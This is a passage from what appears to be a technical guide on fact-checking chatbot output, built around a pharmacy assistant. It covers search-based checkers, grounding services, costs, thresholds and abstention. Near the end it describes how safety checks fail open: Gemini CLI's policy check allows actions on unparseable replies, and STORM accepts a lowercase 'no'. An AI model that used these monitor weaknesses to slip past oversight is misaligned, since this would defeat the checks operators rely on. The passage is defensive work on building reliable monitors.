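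However, the curated database contained summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. The models therefore received the reasoning behind the correct rating, without the competing pages that misled them in Hu and colleagues' tests. Both studies suggest that one accurate, current source is better than many search results. Reputable sources alone aren't enough, since nearly 99% of the sources that the models with web search cited were rated "generally credible".

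A page can also be current and reliable but apply somewhere else. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots accurately answered many of the questions but sometimes presented old information as current, or rules from one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. The pharmacy's checker could similarly misapply a genuine recall notice from another country, where the manufacturer sells different batches.

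### Search can make models worse at declining to answer

When no source can settle a question, a model should say so. Search seems to make this harder. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no proper answer. The unanswerable ones asked about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), assumed something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or were ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?", the country or the American state).

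With search, the models' average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of the other questions that they correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. They did worst on ambiguous questions, declining only 22.0% with search and 27.7% without. For example, a search for the capital of Georgia finds an answer, but the results may not show that "Georgia" could mean either the country or the US state.

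The drop was smaller for most of these models than the average suggests. Hermes3-3B, a very small model, fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight fell on average only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. A language model graded the answers and matched human graders only 84% of the time, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence. As o4-mini searched more, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, while the share of unanswerable questions it declined kept falling.

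The models also declined more often when the search results contained "negative evidence", such as a page stating that nobody knows the answer. Such pages are rare for recalls because manufacturers don't regularly announce that they have recalled nothing. A checker usually has to infer the absence of a recall from a complete list.

Commercial chatbots may show a similar tradeoff. *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (Axios, 2025) describes a study by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The study found that chatbots spread false information at twice the rate of a year earlier. During that year, developers had given the chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions, so the study can't isolate the effect of search.

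### Copied errors and pages written by models

A second website, like a second judge, is a useful check only if its errors are independent of the first's. A checker that only counts pages will treat two copies of a wrong dose as extra confirmation. *GauntletScore* counts evidence with a shared origin only once, and accepts a contradiction only when two of its models agree on it. Shared origins are hard to find because websites often copy without giving a source.

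Pages written by language models are worse for a checker meant to be independent of models. Suppose someone uses a model to write pages for a health website, and the model repeats an outdated dose that the pharmacy's assistant also learned. The checker finds the page, and the verifier correctly concludes that it supports the assistant's claim. The customer gets the wrong dose because the evidence contains the same error as the assistant's answer.

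A page that a model wrote from a genuine document may still contain new errors. *GauntletScore* reports that in October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on a leaderboard that tests how faithfully models summarise documents. A website that used such a model to rewrite recall notices could easily publish a wrong batch number or date.

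It is unclear how often this happens in practice, because we lack good current figures for the share of search results that are AI-written. The closest recent figure is from Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), which reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. But fact-checkers choose material because it looks suspicious or is spreading, so the share among ordinary search results could be very different. Some people also plant false pages deliberately, although in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots handled 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda surprisingly well.

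Publishing a correction doesn't reliably stop chatbots from repeating a false claim. In a test published in August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims and fake images before and after writing articles about them. Before the articles, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash all described a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. Of the three, only Grok is listed as making a mistake about that picture afterwards. Two Gemini models still said that a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission was genuine, and Grok made a new error, denying that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York.

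Corrections may therefore have helped, but chatbots' answers also vary from day to day, and Full Fact picked its examples from material it was already investigating. Most of these examples were images and videos, which are harder to look up than a drug recall. Still, the test is a reason not to assume that a model will find and use a correction just because it is online.

Outside English, there may be too few sources to correct anything. The tests of RealTiCheck and the tests on changing facts were in English, and RealTiCheck's trial relied on American sources, so neither shows how well a checker would handle a recall that only a Polish regulator had announced. An English query might miss the notice or find the same ingredient under another brand name. A pharmacy that serves customers in several languages should measure source coverage separately for each language, because an average could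 hide one in which the checker finds almost nothing.

### Remedies and what they cost

Restricting the checker to approved sources keeps out most copied and machine-written pages. This improved RealTiCheck's results, but it also means the checker can miss evidence published elsewhere. For example, if a journalist limits RealTiCheck to a few news sites, it will miss an official announcement that none of them has reported yet. For drug recalls, the approved list should start with the regulator and the manufacturer rather than newspapers.

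Requiring several independent sources protects against a mistake in any one of them, but it delays confirmation of new facts. A new recall comes from a single source, the manufacturer or the regulator, and every news story about it repeats the same notice. A checker that required two independent sources would leave most real recalls unresolved. One source is enough if it is the organisation that made the decision.

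To judge whether evidence is current, software should record when a recall took effect and when the checker read the page, rather than rely on the date at the top of the page. However, many useful pages don't give a clear date for the event they describe, and a rule that strictly requires one would discard them.

Another option is to filter out unreliable pages, but a weak model can remove the wrong ones. With filtering, GPT-5.4 mini did better when the evidence included doctored pages and slightly worse when there were none. For GLM-4.7-Flash, a weaker model, filtering reduced accuracy on the doctored sets from 34.8% to 19.8% when the page addresses were visible.

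Finally, the checker needs an explicit "unresolved" verdict and should record the reason each time it gives one. This lowers the share of claims it decides and gives the pharmacists more work, but without it, the checker has to rule claims true or false even when its sources lack the evidence to decide.

For the recall statement, the pharmacy could combine these remedies as follows:

1. Rewrite the claim with the manufacturer, the product, the country and the dates that "last week" refers to.
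2. Have ordinary software fetch the regulator's recall list and the manufacturer's notices, instead of relying on a search engine.
3. If a notice matches the product, country and dates, mark the claim as supported, and give the customer the batch numbers from the notice rather than from the assistant.
4. If the list loads but contains no such recall, hold the statement back and ask a pharmacist to check for letters from the manufacturer.
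5. If the list doesn't load, or the notices conflict, return "unresolved" and try again an hour later.

The fourth step needs a person even if the list is very good. In the earlier calculation, where the checker found support for 98% of true claims, 28% of the claims it found no support for were true. If the software deleted every claim without support, some customers would never learn that their tablets were on a recall list. Until the pharmacist replies, the assistant can tell the customer that it couldn't confirm a recall and ask him to have the batch number checked before he takes another tablet.

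## What checking costs and where to run it

Checking an answer against the web can cost far more than writing it. For one answer, the bill is roughly

cost = n × s × p + m,

where n is the number of claims, s the number of searches per claim, p the price of a search, and m the charge for the text that the checking model reads and writes. Providers bill this text by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. The last term is rarely small, because the model has to read whatever the searches bring back.

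Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, counted 23 claims and 23 searches for a typical answer checked with VeriScore. At $0.75 per 1,000 Google searches, the searches cost about 1.7 cents. The check also takes 37 model calls, 14 to extract claims (one per sentence) and 23 to judge them (one per claim).

In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated both parts using an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched the web to check misleading news articles written by other models. Checking cost 17.9 cents for an article by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 16.9 cents for one by GPT-5.4, about 13 times the cost of writing them. The average across seven models was also 17.9 cents, with 11.5 cents for searches and 6.4 for the agent's tokens. This is close to SAFE's 19 cents per answer. For the cheapest writer, Grok-4.1-Fast, checking cost 169 times as much as writing,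 mainly because writing cost only about an eighth of a cent.

The finding that searches account for two-thirds of the cost depends on the price of a search. Huang and colleagues assumed 2.5 cents per search, which implies about 4.6 searches per article. Their price is 33 times the one in Rajendhran and colleagues' estimate. At the lower price, the same searches would cost a third of a cent and the total would fall to about 6.7 cents, nearly all of it for tokens. Developers should therefore compare search prices before deciding where to cut costs.

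A small model can also reduce the cost. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a checker built on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The checker plans searches, summarises each article, combines the summaries, searches again if something is missing, and gives a verdict. The paper puts the cost at about $1 per 100 claims, compared with $3 for GPT-4o with web search. It isn't clear whether the $1 includes search fees, but at the lower search price, three searches per claim would add only about 23 cents.

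On 500 real-world claims, ClaimCheck was right 76.4% of the time and GPT-4o 74.6%. The difference could be due to chance, but GPT-4o had an advantage because its searches could return the fact-checks that the correct labels came from. On a sample of 100 claims, ClaimCheck did no better with a model eight times larger. Switching off the smaller model's step-by-step reasoning saved only five seconds per claim and lowered accuracy from 75% to 54%.

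But the pharmacy shouldn't copy ClaimCheck's rules for verdicts. Putta and colleagues instruct the model to mark a claim as refuted if no credible source supports it. This works well on a test where 61% of the claims are refuted, but a failed search proves much less in a pharmacy, where most claims are true.

### A million answers a day

Suppose a large health service gives a million answers a day, each containing ten claims, and checking a claim costs one cent. Checking every claim costs $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year. Checking a random 1% of the answers costs $1,000 a day.

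If 2% of the answers are bad, there are 20,000 bad answers a day. A checker that examines every answer before display and catches 90% of the bad ones lets 2,000 through. If it catches 60%, which is about what the best open-web checkers managed on individual claims, 8,000 get through. If a 1% sample of the logs is checked instead, all 20,000 reach users, because the check happens after display. It can help later users, but only if somebody fixes the problems it turns up.

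Sampling protects users better when an error recurs often. If the assistant gives the same wrong dose 1,000 times a day, the day's sample will include about ten cases, and the service will probably find the problem within a day. If it does so 20 times a day, the day's sample has an 82% chance of including none of them, and on average more than 100 people will receive the wrong dose before a case appears in a sample.

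A sample is much better at measuring the overall error rate. If the service checked 10,000 answers with the imaginary pharmacy checker, which has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate, it would estimate the error rate at 2%, give or take 0.6 percentage points. This assumes the service knows the checker's two rates exactly, which it won't.

The formula also leaves out the cost of human review. With a 5% false positive rate, full checking would flag 49,000 good answers a day along with the 18,000 bad ones. If a pharmacist paid $60 an hour spent two minutes on each flag, reviewing them all would cost $134,000 a day, more than the checks themselves. A more expensive checker with fewer false alarms could easily be cheaper overall.

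### Blocking, streaming, correcting and auditing

Full checking prevents harm only if it finishes before the user acts on the answer. VeriScore took an average of 104 seconds per answer in Rajendhran and colleagues' tests. ClaimCheck took 66 seconds per claim on a data-centre chip and 79 on a consumer graphics card. Checking ten claims at once on ten machines would keep the delay to about a minute, but few customers will wait that long for a reply. GPT-4o with search was more expensive than ClaimCheck but took only about a second per claim.

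The developer can run a check at four points:

| Where the check runs | Time available | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before display | A second or two | The checker misses an error or blocks a good answer |
| While the answer streams | A fraction of a second per piece | The user reads a false statement before the check stops the rest |
| Just after display | Perhaps a minute | The user has already left or acted |
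| In the logs | Hours or days | Every user in the meantime gets the bad answer |

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to check an answer as it streams. Synchronous mode, the default, scans each piece of the answer before displaying it. Asynchronous mode displays each piece at once, scans it in the background and blocks only what comes after a problem. If the first sentence contains the wrong dose, asynchronous mode can block the rest of the answer, but the user will already have been shown the dose.

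The size of the pieces affects both cost and accuracy. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), the software checks every 50 characters by default, so a 1,500-character answer triggers 30 checks. An interval of 500 characters would need only three. Longer pieces are also better for checking facts. "You can take this painkiller with your blood thinner" is 52 characters, so a 50-character piece would cut off the end of the sentence and leave out any qualification that followed, such as "but only for a day or two".

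Web searches are too slow to block an answer, so they are better suited to corrections made after the answer is displayed. The assistant could show the harmless parts immediately and hold back the sentence about the drug interaction until the search finishes. If it has already shown that sentence, it can post a correction in the chat, though the customer may have left by then. Checks on actions have to run first, because an agent that has cancelled a prescription may not be able to restore it before the patient misses a dose.

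### Fast checks against supplied documents

Checks that take less than a second are generally grounding checks, which need no search. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes one such design, HaluGate. vLLM is an open-source project that makes software for running language models. HaluGate takes its evidence from tools that the assistant has just used, such as a database lookup:

1. A small classifier reads the user's question and decides whether it calls for facts. This takes about 12 milliseconds. Requests for poems or computer code skip the remaining steps.
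2. Software collects the tool results.
3. A second small model marks each word of the answer that the results don't support.
4. An entailment classifier compares each marked passage with the results. It drops the mark if the results do support the passage, and otherwise labels the passage as contradicted or merely unsupported.
5. Depending on the settings, the software blocks the answer, adds a visible warning, attaches a hidden warning for other software to act on, or only logs the problem.

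The whole check typically takes 76 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and 162 in the slowest 1% of cases. Longer evidence takes more time, about 365 milliseconds for 16,000 tokens.

HaluGate's accuracy is less impressive than its speed. Used alone, the model in step 3 misses nearly half of the unsupported passages, and a third of its flags are wrong. Step 4 can remove false alarms but can't find passages that step 3 missed, so the full system must also miss nearly half. When no tool has supplied evidence for a factual question, HaluGate labels the answer "unverified" instead of passing it without a warning, and other checkers should do the same.

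vLLM estimates that using GPT-4 as a judge takes two to five seconds and costs one to three cents per request. This comes from a project promoting an alternative, and GPT-4 is old. Taken at face value, it would mean $10,000 to $30,000 a day for a million answers. Replacing an LLM judge with web searches would then raise the bill several times over, while replacing it with a small classifier would cut it.

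NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails can check facts with a general LLM, the small AlignScore classifier, or Lynx, a model built to detect unsupported statements. AlignScore takes 45 milliseconds per check. Lynx comes in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but the guide gives no timing for it. Developers can turn the fact check on for important questions and leave it off for small talk. If the checking model reasons before it answers, they should raise the default limit of 1,024 tokens, because the reasoning may use all of them and trigger a block.

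The large cloud companies sell similar checks:

| Service | Stated speed | What it accepts | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | None given | Up to 100,000 characters of sources and a 5,000-character answer | Two scores, with optional blocking |
| Google check grounding | Under 500 milliseconds | Up to 200 passages of 10,000 characters each | A score and supporting passages for each sentence |
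| Microsoft groundedness detection | A fast mode and a slower one | Sources and answers in English | A verdict, with an optional explanation or rewritten answer |

The default settings can be wrong for a chatbot. AWS has two versions of its check, Classic and Standard, and says Classic doesn't support conversational uses. But Classic is the default, and a developer who has chosen Standard will be switched back to Classic if they update the settings without naming a version. The two versions can also score the same answer differently, so a threshold chosen for one may not suit the other.

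Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* explains that the service treats each sentence as one claim and skips sentences such as "Here is what I found." The overall score is roughly the share of sentences that the sources support. In Google's example, an answer that correctly names the director of *Titanic* but wrongly lists Brad Pitt among its stars scores 0.54. Because this average can hide one dangerous sentence, the pharmacy should turn on scores for each sentence and use the lowest score among the sentences about drugs to decide whether to block the answer.

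Microsoft recommends its fast mode for live use and the mode that explains its verdicts for development. Explanations take longer and cost extra, according to its *Quickstart*.

None of these services looks for evidence itself. They could check the pharmacy's statement about last week's recall only if other software had already fetched the recall notice. Evidence for a dose is easy to supply, because the pharmacy can store the current labels and doesn't have to pay for searches.

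### One pass instead of many

VeriFastScore saves time by searching before it extracts claims, the reverse of the usual order. It uses each sentence of the answer as a search query, then gives the answer and all the results to one small model, which lists the claims and labels each one as supported or unsupported in a single call. This reduces the searches from 23 to 14, the search cost from about 1.7 cents to 1.1, and the average time from 104 seconds to 23. The model needed special training for this task. GPT-4o, given three worked examples, found no claims in 29% of cases.

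VeriFastScore, the faster method, reproduced both claim and label for 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different label to 17.6%, and left out 15%. Disagreement with VeriScore isn't always a mistake, and VeriFastScore caught more unsupported claims in the EAVer comparison. But a manual review of 21 answers found missing claims in about 29% of them. In half of those, the model had extracted claims only from the last few sentences. An answer that begins with a wrong dose could then pass because the model never checked the dose. Of the wrong labels in the review, 76% marked an unsupported claim as supported.

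These faults matter less for tracking quality. VeriFastScore ranked 12 models much as VeriScore did, and the two tools' scores had a correlation of 0.94. VeriFastScore is a sensible tool for auditing logs, but at 23 seconds it is still too slow for most live chats.

### Searching only when the model is unsure

Another way to save searches is to let the model answer from memory when its answer seems reliable. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, base this decision on the model's certainty and consistency. Certainty is roughly the gap between the probabilities the model gives to "true" and "false". To measure consistency, they have the model explain the claim twice, once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false, and use an entailment classifier to measure how far the explanations contradict each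 other. For example, if the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the right answer will mention Canberra in both explanations.

If the model's certainty and the consistency of its explanations are both high, it gives a verdict without searching. If certainty is high but consistency is low, it searches for the point on which its explanations differ. If consistency is high but certainty is low, it identifies the missing information and searches for that. If both are low, it runs a longer search over several rounds.

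With GPT-4o, the method reached an F1 score of 0.76 on false claims that require combining several facts, compared with 0.66 for an earlier method that relied on the model's stated confidence. Wang and colleagues don't report how many searches or how much money the method saves.

It could even cost more than searching every time. At the lower search price, searching and reading ten short extracts costs about 0.15 cents. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's prices, that pays for only about 100 tokens of writing, and the two explanations alone would probably use more. At 2.5 cents per search, the cost of searching and reading would pay for about 1,700 tokens, so skipping searches makes much more sense.

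As with EAVer, the model can be confident about an outdated dose, so the pharmacy should still look up every dose. The confidence scores were also unreliable. On scientific claims, GPT-4o's differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points. The method's fixed thresholds also give no guarantee about the error rate, though other routing methods can provide one.

### Caching and checking only what is dangerous

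Many customers ask the same questions, so a checker can store its verdicts and reuse them. If 80% of the claims in the million answers had a stored verdict, the daily bill would fall from $100,000 to about $20,000, and checking those claims would add no noticeable delay.

A stored verdict that is wrong or outdated reaches everyone who asks, so each one should include the version of the source behind it. The pharmacy can keep a verdict about a dose until the label changes, but should discard one about a recall within an hour or so. Matching claims by general similarity is also risky, because "safe for two days" and "safe every day" look alike. A safer option is to store the retrieved pages and run the verifier again for each new claim. This saves the search fees but not the token costs. By Huang and colleagues' figures, it would cut the total cost by up to two-thirds, but by only about 5%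 at the lower search price.

Checking only dangerous topics saves more. If 5% of the claims concern doses, interactions or warning signs, checking all of those costs $5,000 a day, and checking a 1% sample of the rest adds $950. But nearly all errors on other topics then reach users, including some that nobody had thought of as dangerous.

The filter that selects dangerous claims for checking also makes mistakes. If it recognises 95% of them and the checker catches 90% of the errors it receives, the combined detection rate is 85.5%. HaluGate and NVIDIA's example both make this selection from the user's question, which is risky because a harmless question can get a dangerous answer. A customer might ask for a short rhyme to help her remember when to take her tablets. A filter could class the request as creative writing and skip the check, even if the rhyme tells her to take twice the maximum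 dose. The pharmacy should also scan the answer and check any sentence that contains a drug name or a number of tablets. Ordinary software can do the scan in a few milliseconds.

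## Setting thresholds, abstaining and combining checkers

A verdict has to lead to an action, such as blocking the answer, adding a warning or calling a pharmacist. The right action depends on the checker's precision, which falls as bad answers become rarer or false alarms become more common.

Suppose 2% of the pharmacy assistant's 10,000 daily answers are harmful, and the pharmacy can choose between two checkers. Both catch 90% of the harmful answers, but one has a false positive rate of 15% and the other 4%.

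| | 15% false positive rate | 4% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 180 | 180 |
| False flags | 1,470 | 392 |
| Precision | 11% | 31% |
| Harmful answers missed | 20 | 20 |
| Hours to review every flag, at two minutes each | 55 | 19 |

If the pharmacy blocks every flagged answer, the first checker stops about eight good answers for each bad one, and the second stops about two. If the pharmacy adds warnings instead, the first checker puts one on every sixth answer. Nine in ten would be needless, and customers would soon ignore them all. If pharmacists review the flagged answers, the first checker would keep about seven of them busy all day, and the second would keep two or three busy.

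When harmful answers are rare, reducing false positives improves precision far more than catching the last few harmful answers. Catching all 200 harmful answers would raise the second checker's precision only from 31% to 34%, while cutting its false positive rate to 1% would raise it to 65%.

High precision isn't enough, though. Of the independent checkers that Kim and colleagues tested on citations, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest precision (16.3% at a 2% base rate), but it missed more than half of the bad references.

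### Matching the action to the flag

Let H be the harm avoided by blocking a bad answer, and C the cost of blocking a good one. Blocking is worthwhile if

precision > C / (C + H).

If missing a drug interaction is 50 times as bad as blocking a good answer, a precision of 2% is enough, and even the worse checker is precise enough. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be for the name of a tablet's manufacturer, precision has to exceed 50%, and neither checker is precise enough. This comparison should use the precision of flags near the threshold, since the average over all flags also includes obvious cases.

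Some harms are so rare that most flags will be false whatever the developer does. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. At that base rate, only about one in 90 flags from the better checker would be right. OpenAI accepts some false positives to detect enough of these conversations. That is reasonable if a flag leads to a minor intervention, such as showing a helpline number, but not if it ends the conversation.

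A correct flag doesn't help if nobody acts on it in time. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) therefore propose, in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, crediting a fraud detector only if the victim never does what the fraudster wanted.

### Combining two checkers

Two checkers can work together in either of two simple ways. The system can flag an answer if either checker objects, or only if both do. Suppose that both have a 90% detection rate and a 4% false positive rate, and that their errors are independent:

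| Rule | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 90% | 4% | 31% |
| Flag if either objects | 99% | 7.8% | 20% |
| Flag only if both object | 81% | 0.16% | 91% |

The pharmacy might flag a dose if either checker finds an error, because missing one is so dangerous, but block an answer about opening hours only if both do. Real checkers make some of the same mistakes, so combining them will help less than if their errors were independent.

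Combining a good checker with others can also make the results worse. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-generated images, compared a single detector with a combination of several. At a 1% base rate, the single detector had a precision of 57% and the combination only 13%, because the combination's false positive rate was more than nine times as high. The study recommends deriving thresholds from one's own base rate.

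A cascade like the citation checker of Kim and colleagues avoids some of this, because the database lookup runs first and the model checks only what the lookup leaves unresolved. If an LLM judge runs first, the system needs a way to detect when the judge is uncertain.

### Judge, search or abstain

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, built such a system for answers to factual questions:

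1. The judge reads the question and the answer and says "true" or "false" from memory.
2. Software measures the judge's uncertainty from the probabilities it gave to the two words. Uncertainty is highest when they are equal and zero when one of them is certain.
3. If the uncertainty is below a first threshold, the system accepts the verdict.
4. Otherwise, software searches the web for the question and adds the title and a short extract from each of the top three results to the judge's prompt. The judge then gives a new verdict.
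5. If the new uncertainty is below a second threshold, the system accepts the new verdict. If not, it abstains and marks the case for a person.

An earlier system, *Trust or Escalate* (2024), also accepted only confident verdicts, but passed the other cases to a different judge instead of searching.

To choose the two thresholds, the researchers ran the judge on labelled questions, both with and without search. For each possible pair, software counted the verdicts the system would accept and the errors among them. It then selected the pair that accepted the most verdicts while keeping the error rate under a set limit.

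But a low error rate on the labelled questions could be luck. The researchers therefore required the Clopper-Pearson bound, a cautious estimate of the true error rate, to be below the limit. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of 58 correct verdicts in a row would be 0.95⁵⁸, or 5.1%, and the chance of 59 would be 4.8%. So even with no errors, 59 accepted verdicts are needed to claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%.

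In general, if there are w errors among m accepted verdicts, the upper bound on the error rate is the rate at which the chance of seeing w or fewer errors is exactly 5%. Claiming an error rate of at most 5% takes 59 accepted verdicts if none are wrong, 93 if one is wrong, and 124 if two are. Claiming at most 1% takes 299 verdicts without an error.

### How many cases the system decided

Badshah and colleagues tested four small judges on answers by two models to four sets of 2,000 questions. The table shows the decided share when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers:

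| Question set | 5% error limit | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 12% | 63% | 91% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 0% | 2% | 24% | 82% |
| PopQA | 0% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 0% | 4% | 49% | 74% |

On Natural Questions at the 20% limit, the judge could decide only 7% of the cases from memory, but 82% when it could also search. At the 5% limit, no combination of judge, model and question set decided more than 21% of the cases, and most decided 5% or less. A pharmacy using these judges at that limit would send nearly everything to a pharmacist. Even if a judge decided 82% of cases, people would still have to review 1,800 of every 10,000 answers.

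It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the search results. As a control, the researchers gave the judge the second prompt but left the space for search results empty. On HotpotQA at the 20% limit, the decided share was 5% from memory, 57% with this control and 74% with real results. Most of the gain therefore occurred without search results, although the 57% conflicts with the paper's discussion, which puts every control without search at 7% or less. The new wording may have made the judge more sceptical of wrong answers. The paper doesn't report this control for Natural Questions.

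Search also increased the judge's uncertainty in 14% to 29% of cases, often because the extracts were only partly relevant or conflicted with each other. The second threshold lets the system abstain when a search has left the judge unsure. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five guard models and found that adding a single harmless, unrelated document reversed some of their verdicts.

A better measure of uncertainty can raise the decided share without loosening the limit. For example, a trained add-on uses the judge's internal activity to predict whether its verdict is correct. This raised the decided share on PopQA at the 5% limit from 0% to 71%, but it requires access to the model's internals.

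### How far to trust the error limit

The average error rate stayed at or below the limit in every test. This doesn't show that every trial met the limit, because an average of 18% can include trials above 20%. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) uses a more informative measure for similar systems, the share of 1,000 random trials in which the limit held. It also reports that thresholds based on GPT-4's unadjusted confidence fell short on some datasets.

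A more serious problem is that the software tries many thresholds. The Clopper-Pearson bound is valid for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but 1,000 labelled questions can produce up to a million pairs, and the one that looks best may do so only by luck. Badshah and colleagues therefore also tested a correction that divides the permitted 5% chance of a false assurance by the number of pairs. With a million pairs and a 5% error limit, the system would need 328 accepted verdicts without an error instead of 59.

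With this correction, the decided share at the 20% limit fell from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, but stayed at 100% on PopQA. The researchers argue that the correction is far too strict, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases, and that the achievable share is much closer to the uncorrected figure. A pharmacy can avoid most of this loss by choosing the thresholds on one half of its labelled answers and calculating the bound on the other half. The pharmacy then tests only one pair on the second half, so no correction is needed.

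Search results also change over time. The researchers repeated the searches for two of the question sets about three months later. About half of the pages were the same, but most results had changed when rank was taken into account. With the old thresholds, the average error rate stayed below the limit, and the decided share moved by at most six percentage points. This is good evidence that ordinary changes in search rankings do little harm. But these questions mostly have settled answers, so the test doesn't show what would happen when a regulator changes a dose.

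### Choosing a limit that suits a safety check

Badshah and colleagues' limit counts false alarms and missed errors equally, which makes it a poor safety limit when bad answers are rare. If 2% of answers are harmful, a checker that passes everything is wrong only 2% of the time, so it meets a 5% limit without catching any harmful answers. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes the same point about prediction in general, noting that a model that never predicts the rare event can be 99% accurate.

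Other systems limit different things:

| System | What it limits | Could a checker that passes everything meet a 5% limit at a 2% base rate? |
|---|---|---|
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* | Share of accepted verdicts that are wrong | Yes |
| *CORA*, for agents that operate phones | Rate of harmful actions carried out | Yes |
| *ConformalGuard*, for phishing emails | Share of legitimate emails flagged | Yes |
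| *CRC-Screen*, for orders of synthetic DNA | Share of hazards missed | No |

*CORA* (2026) suggests a limit of 1%, which would at least require the pharmacy's checker to catch half of the harmful answers. Only the limit in *CRC-Screen* (2026) directly controls missed harm. A pharmacy needs that kind of limit for dangerous topics. It also needs a limit on false alarms, as in *ConformalGuard* (2026), because a checker could otherwise avoid missing harm by flagging every answer.

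Showing that a checker rarely misses harmful answers takes a lot of labelling. To claim that it misses at most 5% of them, the pharmacy must test it on 59 harmful answers, and it must catch every one. If 2% of all answers are harmful, the pharmacy would have to label about 3,000 random answers to find that many.

The labels can also be wrong. In Badshah and colleagues' main tests, a small language model labeled answers as correct or incorrect by comparing them with reference answers. When software required an exact match instead, the share of Natural Questions cases that one judge decided at the 15% limit fell from 56% to zero. The limit therefore controls how often the judge disagrees with whoever supplied the labels, which is a good reason to have pharmacists label the drug answers.

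All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. *ConformalGuard* shows that when the mix of legitimate emails shifts, a false positive limit of α rises to α + ε, where ε is the largest change in the probability of any kind of email. A shift of 10 percentage points therefore raises a 5% limit to 15%. In *CRC-Screen*'s tests on unfamiliar biological families, the measured shifts were between 19 and 44 points, so they mattered far more than the number of labelled examples.

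Monitoring can detect such a shift but doesn't restore the guarantee. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) suggests measuring the shift regularly and resetting the thresholds when it nears the size at which earlier tests exceeded the limit. For the pharmacy, the shift could come from a new drug, a flu outbreak, or customers who write in another language. Attackers are harder to handle because they look for inputs that the labelled answers don't include.

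### When the checker fails or abstains

Checkers also crash, time out and return replies that software can't read. A system that fails closed blocks the answer when this happens, while one that fails open lets it through. The term "fail-safe" is used for both. In *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security design, it means failing closed. In OpenAI's guardrail software, "fail-safe mode" means the system continues as if the check had found nothing. This is the default, and developers must switch on "fail-secure mode" to make a broken check raise an error.

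Microsoft's content filter also fails open. If it is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and the only sign is an error message inside the response. A developer whose software doesn't check for that message could run without a filter for days and take the absence of flags as evidence that the content is safe.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular open-source agent systems and found places in 30 of them where an invalid model reply led to a default action or passed as a normal result. In Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, an optional safety check asks a model whether an action complies with a policy. The check allows the action if the request fails, or if the reply is empty or can't be parsed. Two later safeguards would block the action after an error, but the check has already turned the error into an ordinary "allow",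 so they don't block it.

In another system, STORM, a model must answer "Yes." or "No." when asked whether a topic is appropriate. The code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it approves the topic if the model replies "no" in lower case.

Failing closed has its own cost, since a customer who gets no answer may guess the dose. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a safety system for robots, deals with this by rejecting ordinary actions when a check fails but keeping a few approved in advance, such as stopping or asking a person for help. The pharmacy could prepare a fixed reply in the same way, with the duty pharmacist's number and advice on when to call an ambulance. Its rules might look like this:

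| What happens | Doses, interactions, recalls and warning signs | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence contradicts the claim | Block the answer and show the fixed reply | Remove the sentence |
| The checker abstains | Hold the sentence back and ask a pharmacist | Show it, marked as unconfirmed |
| The checker crashes, times out or returns an unreadable reply | Try once more, then show the fixed reply | Show the answer and check it later |

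The software should log failures separately from abstentions and alert someone if failures become frequent. Developers should test these rules by switching off the search service and by feeding the software empty, late and garbled replies.

### Validating a checker on one's own traffic

Published error rates say little about how a checker will do in a particular pharmacy. Even the mix of harmless cases matters. In tests of software that detects hijacked AI agents, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that one detector's precision was three times as high with ordinary harmless cases as with harmless cases that were hard to tell from attacks. The pharmacy should therefore use its own logged answers:

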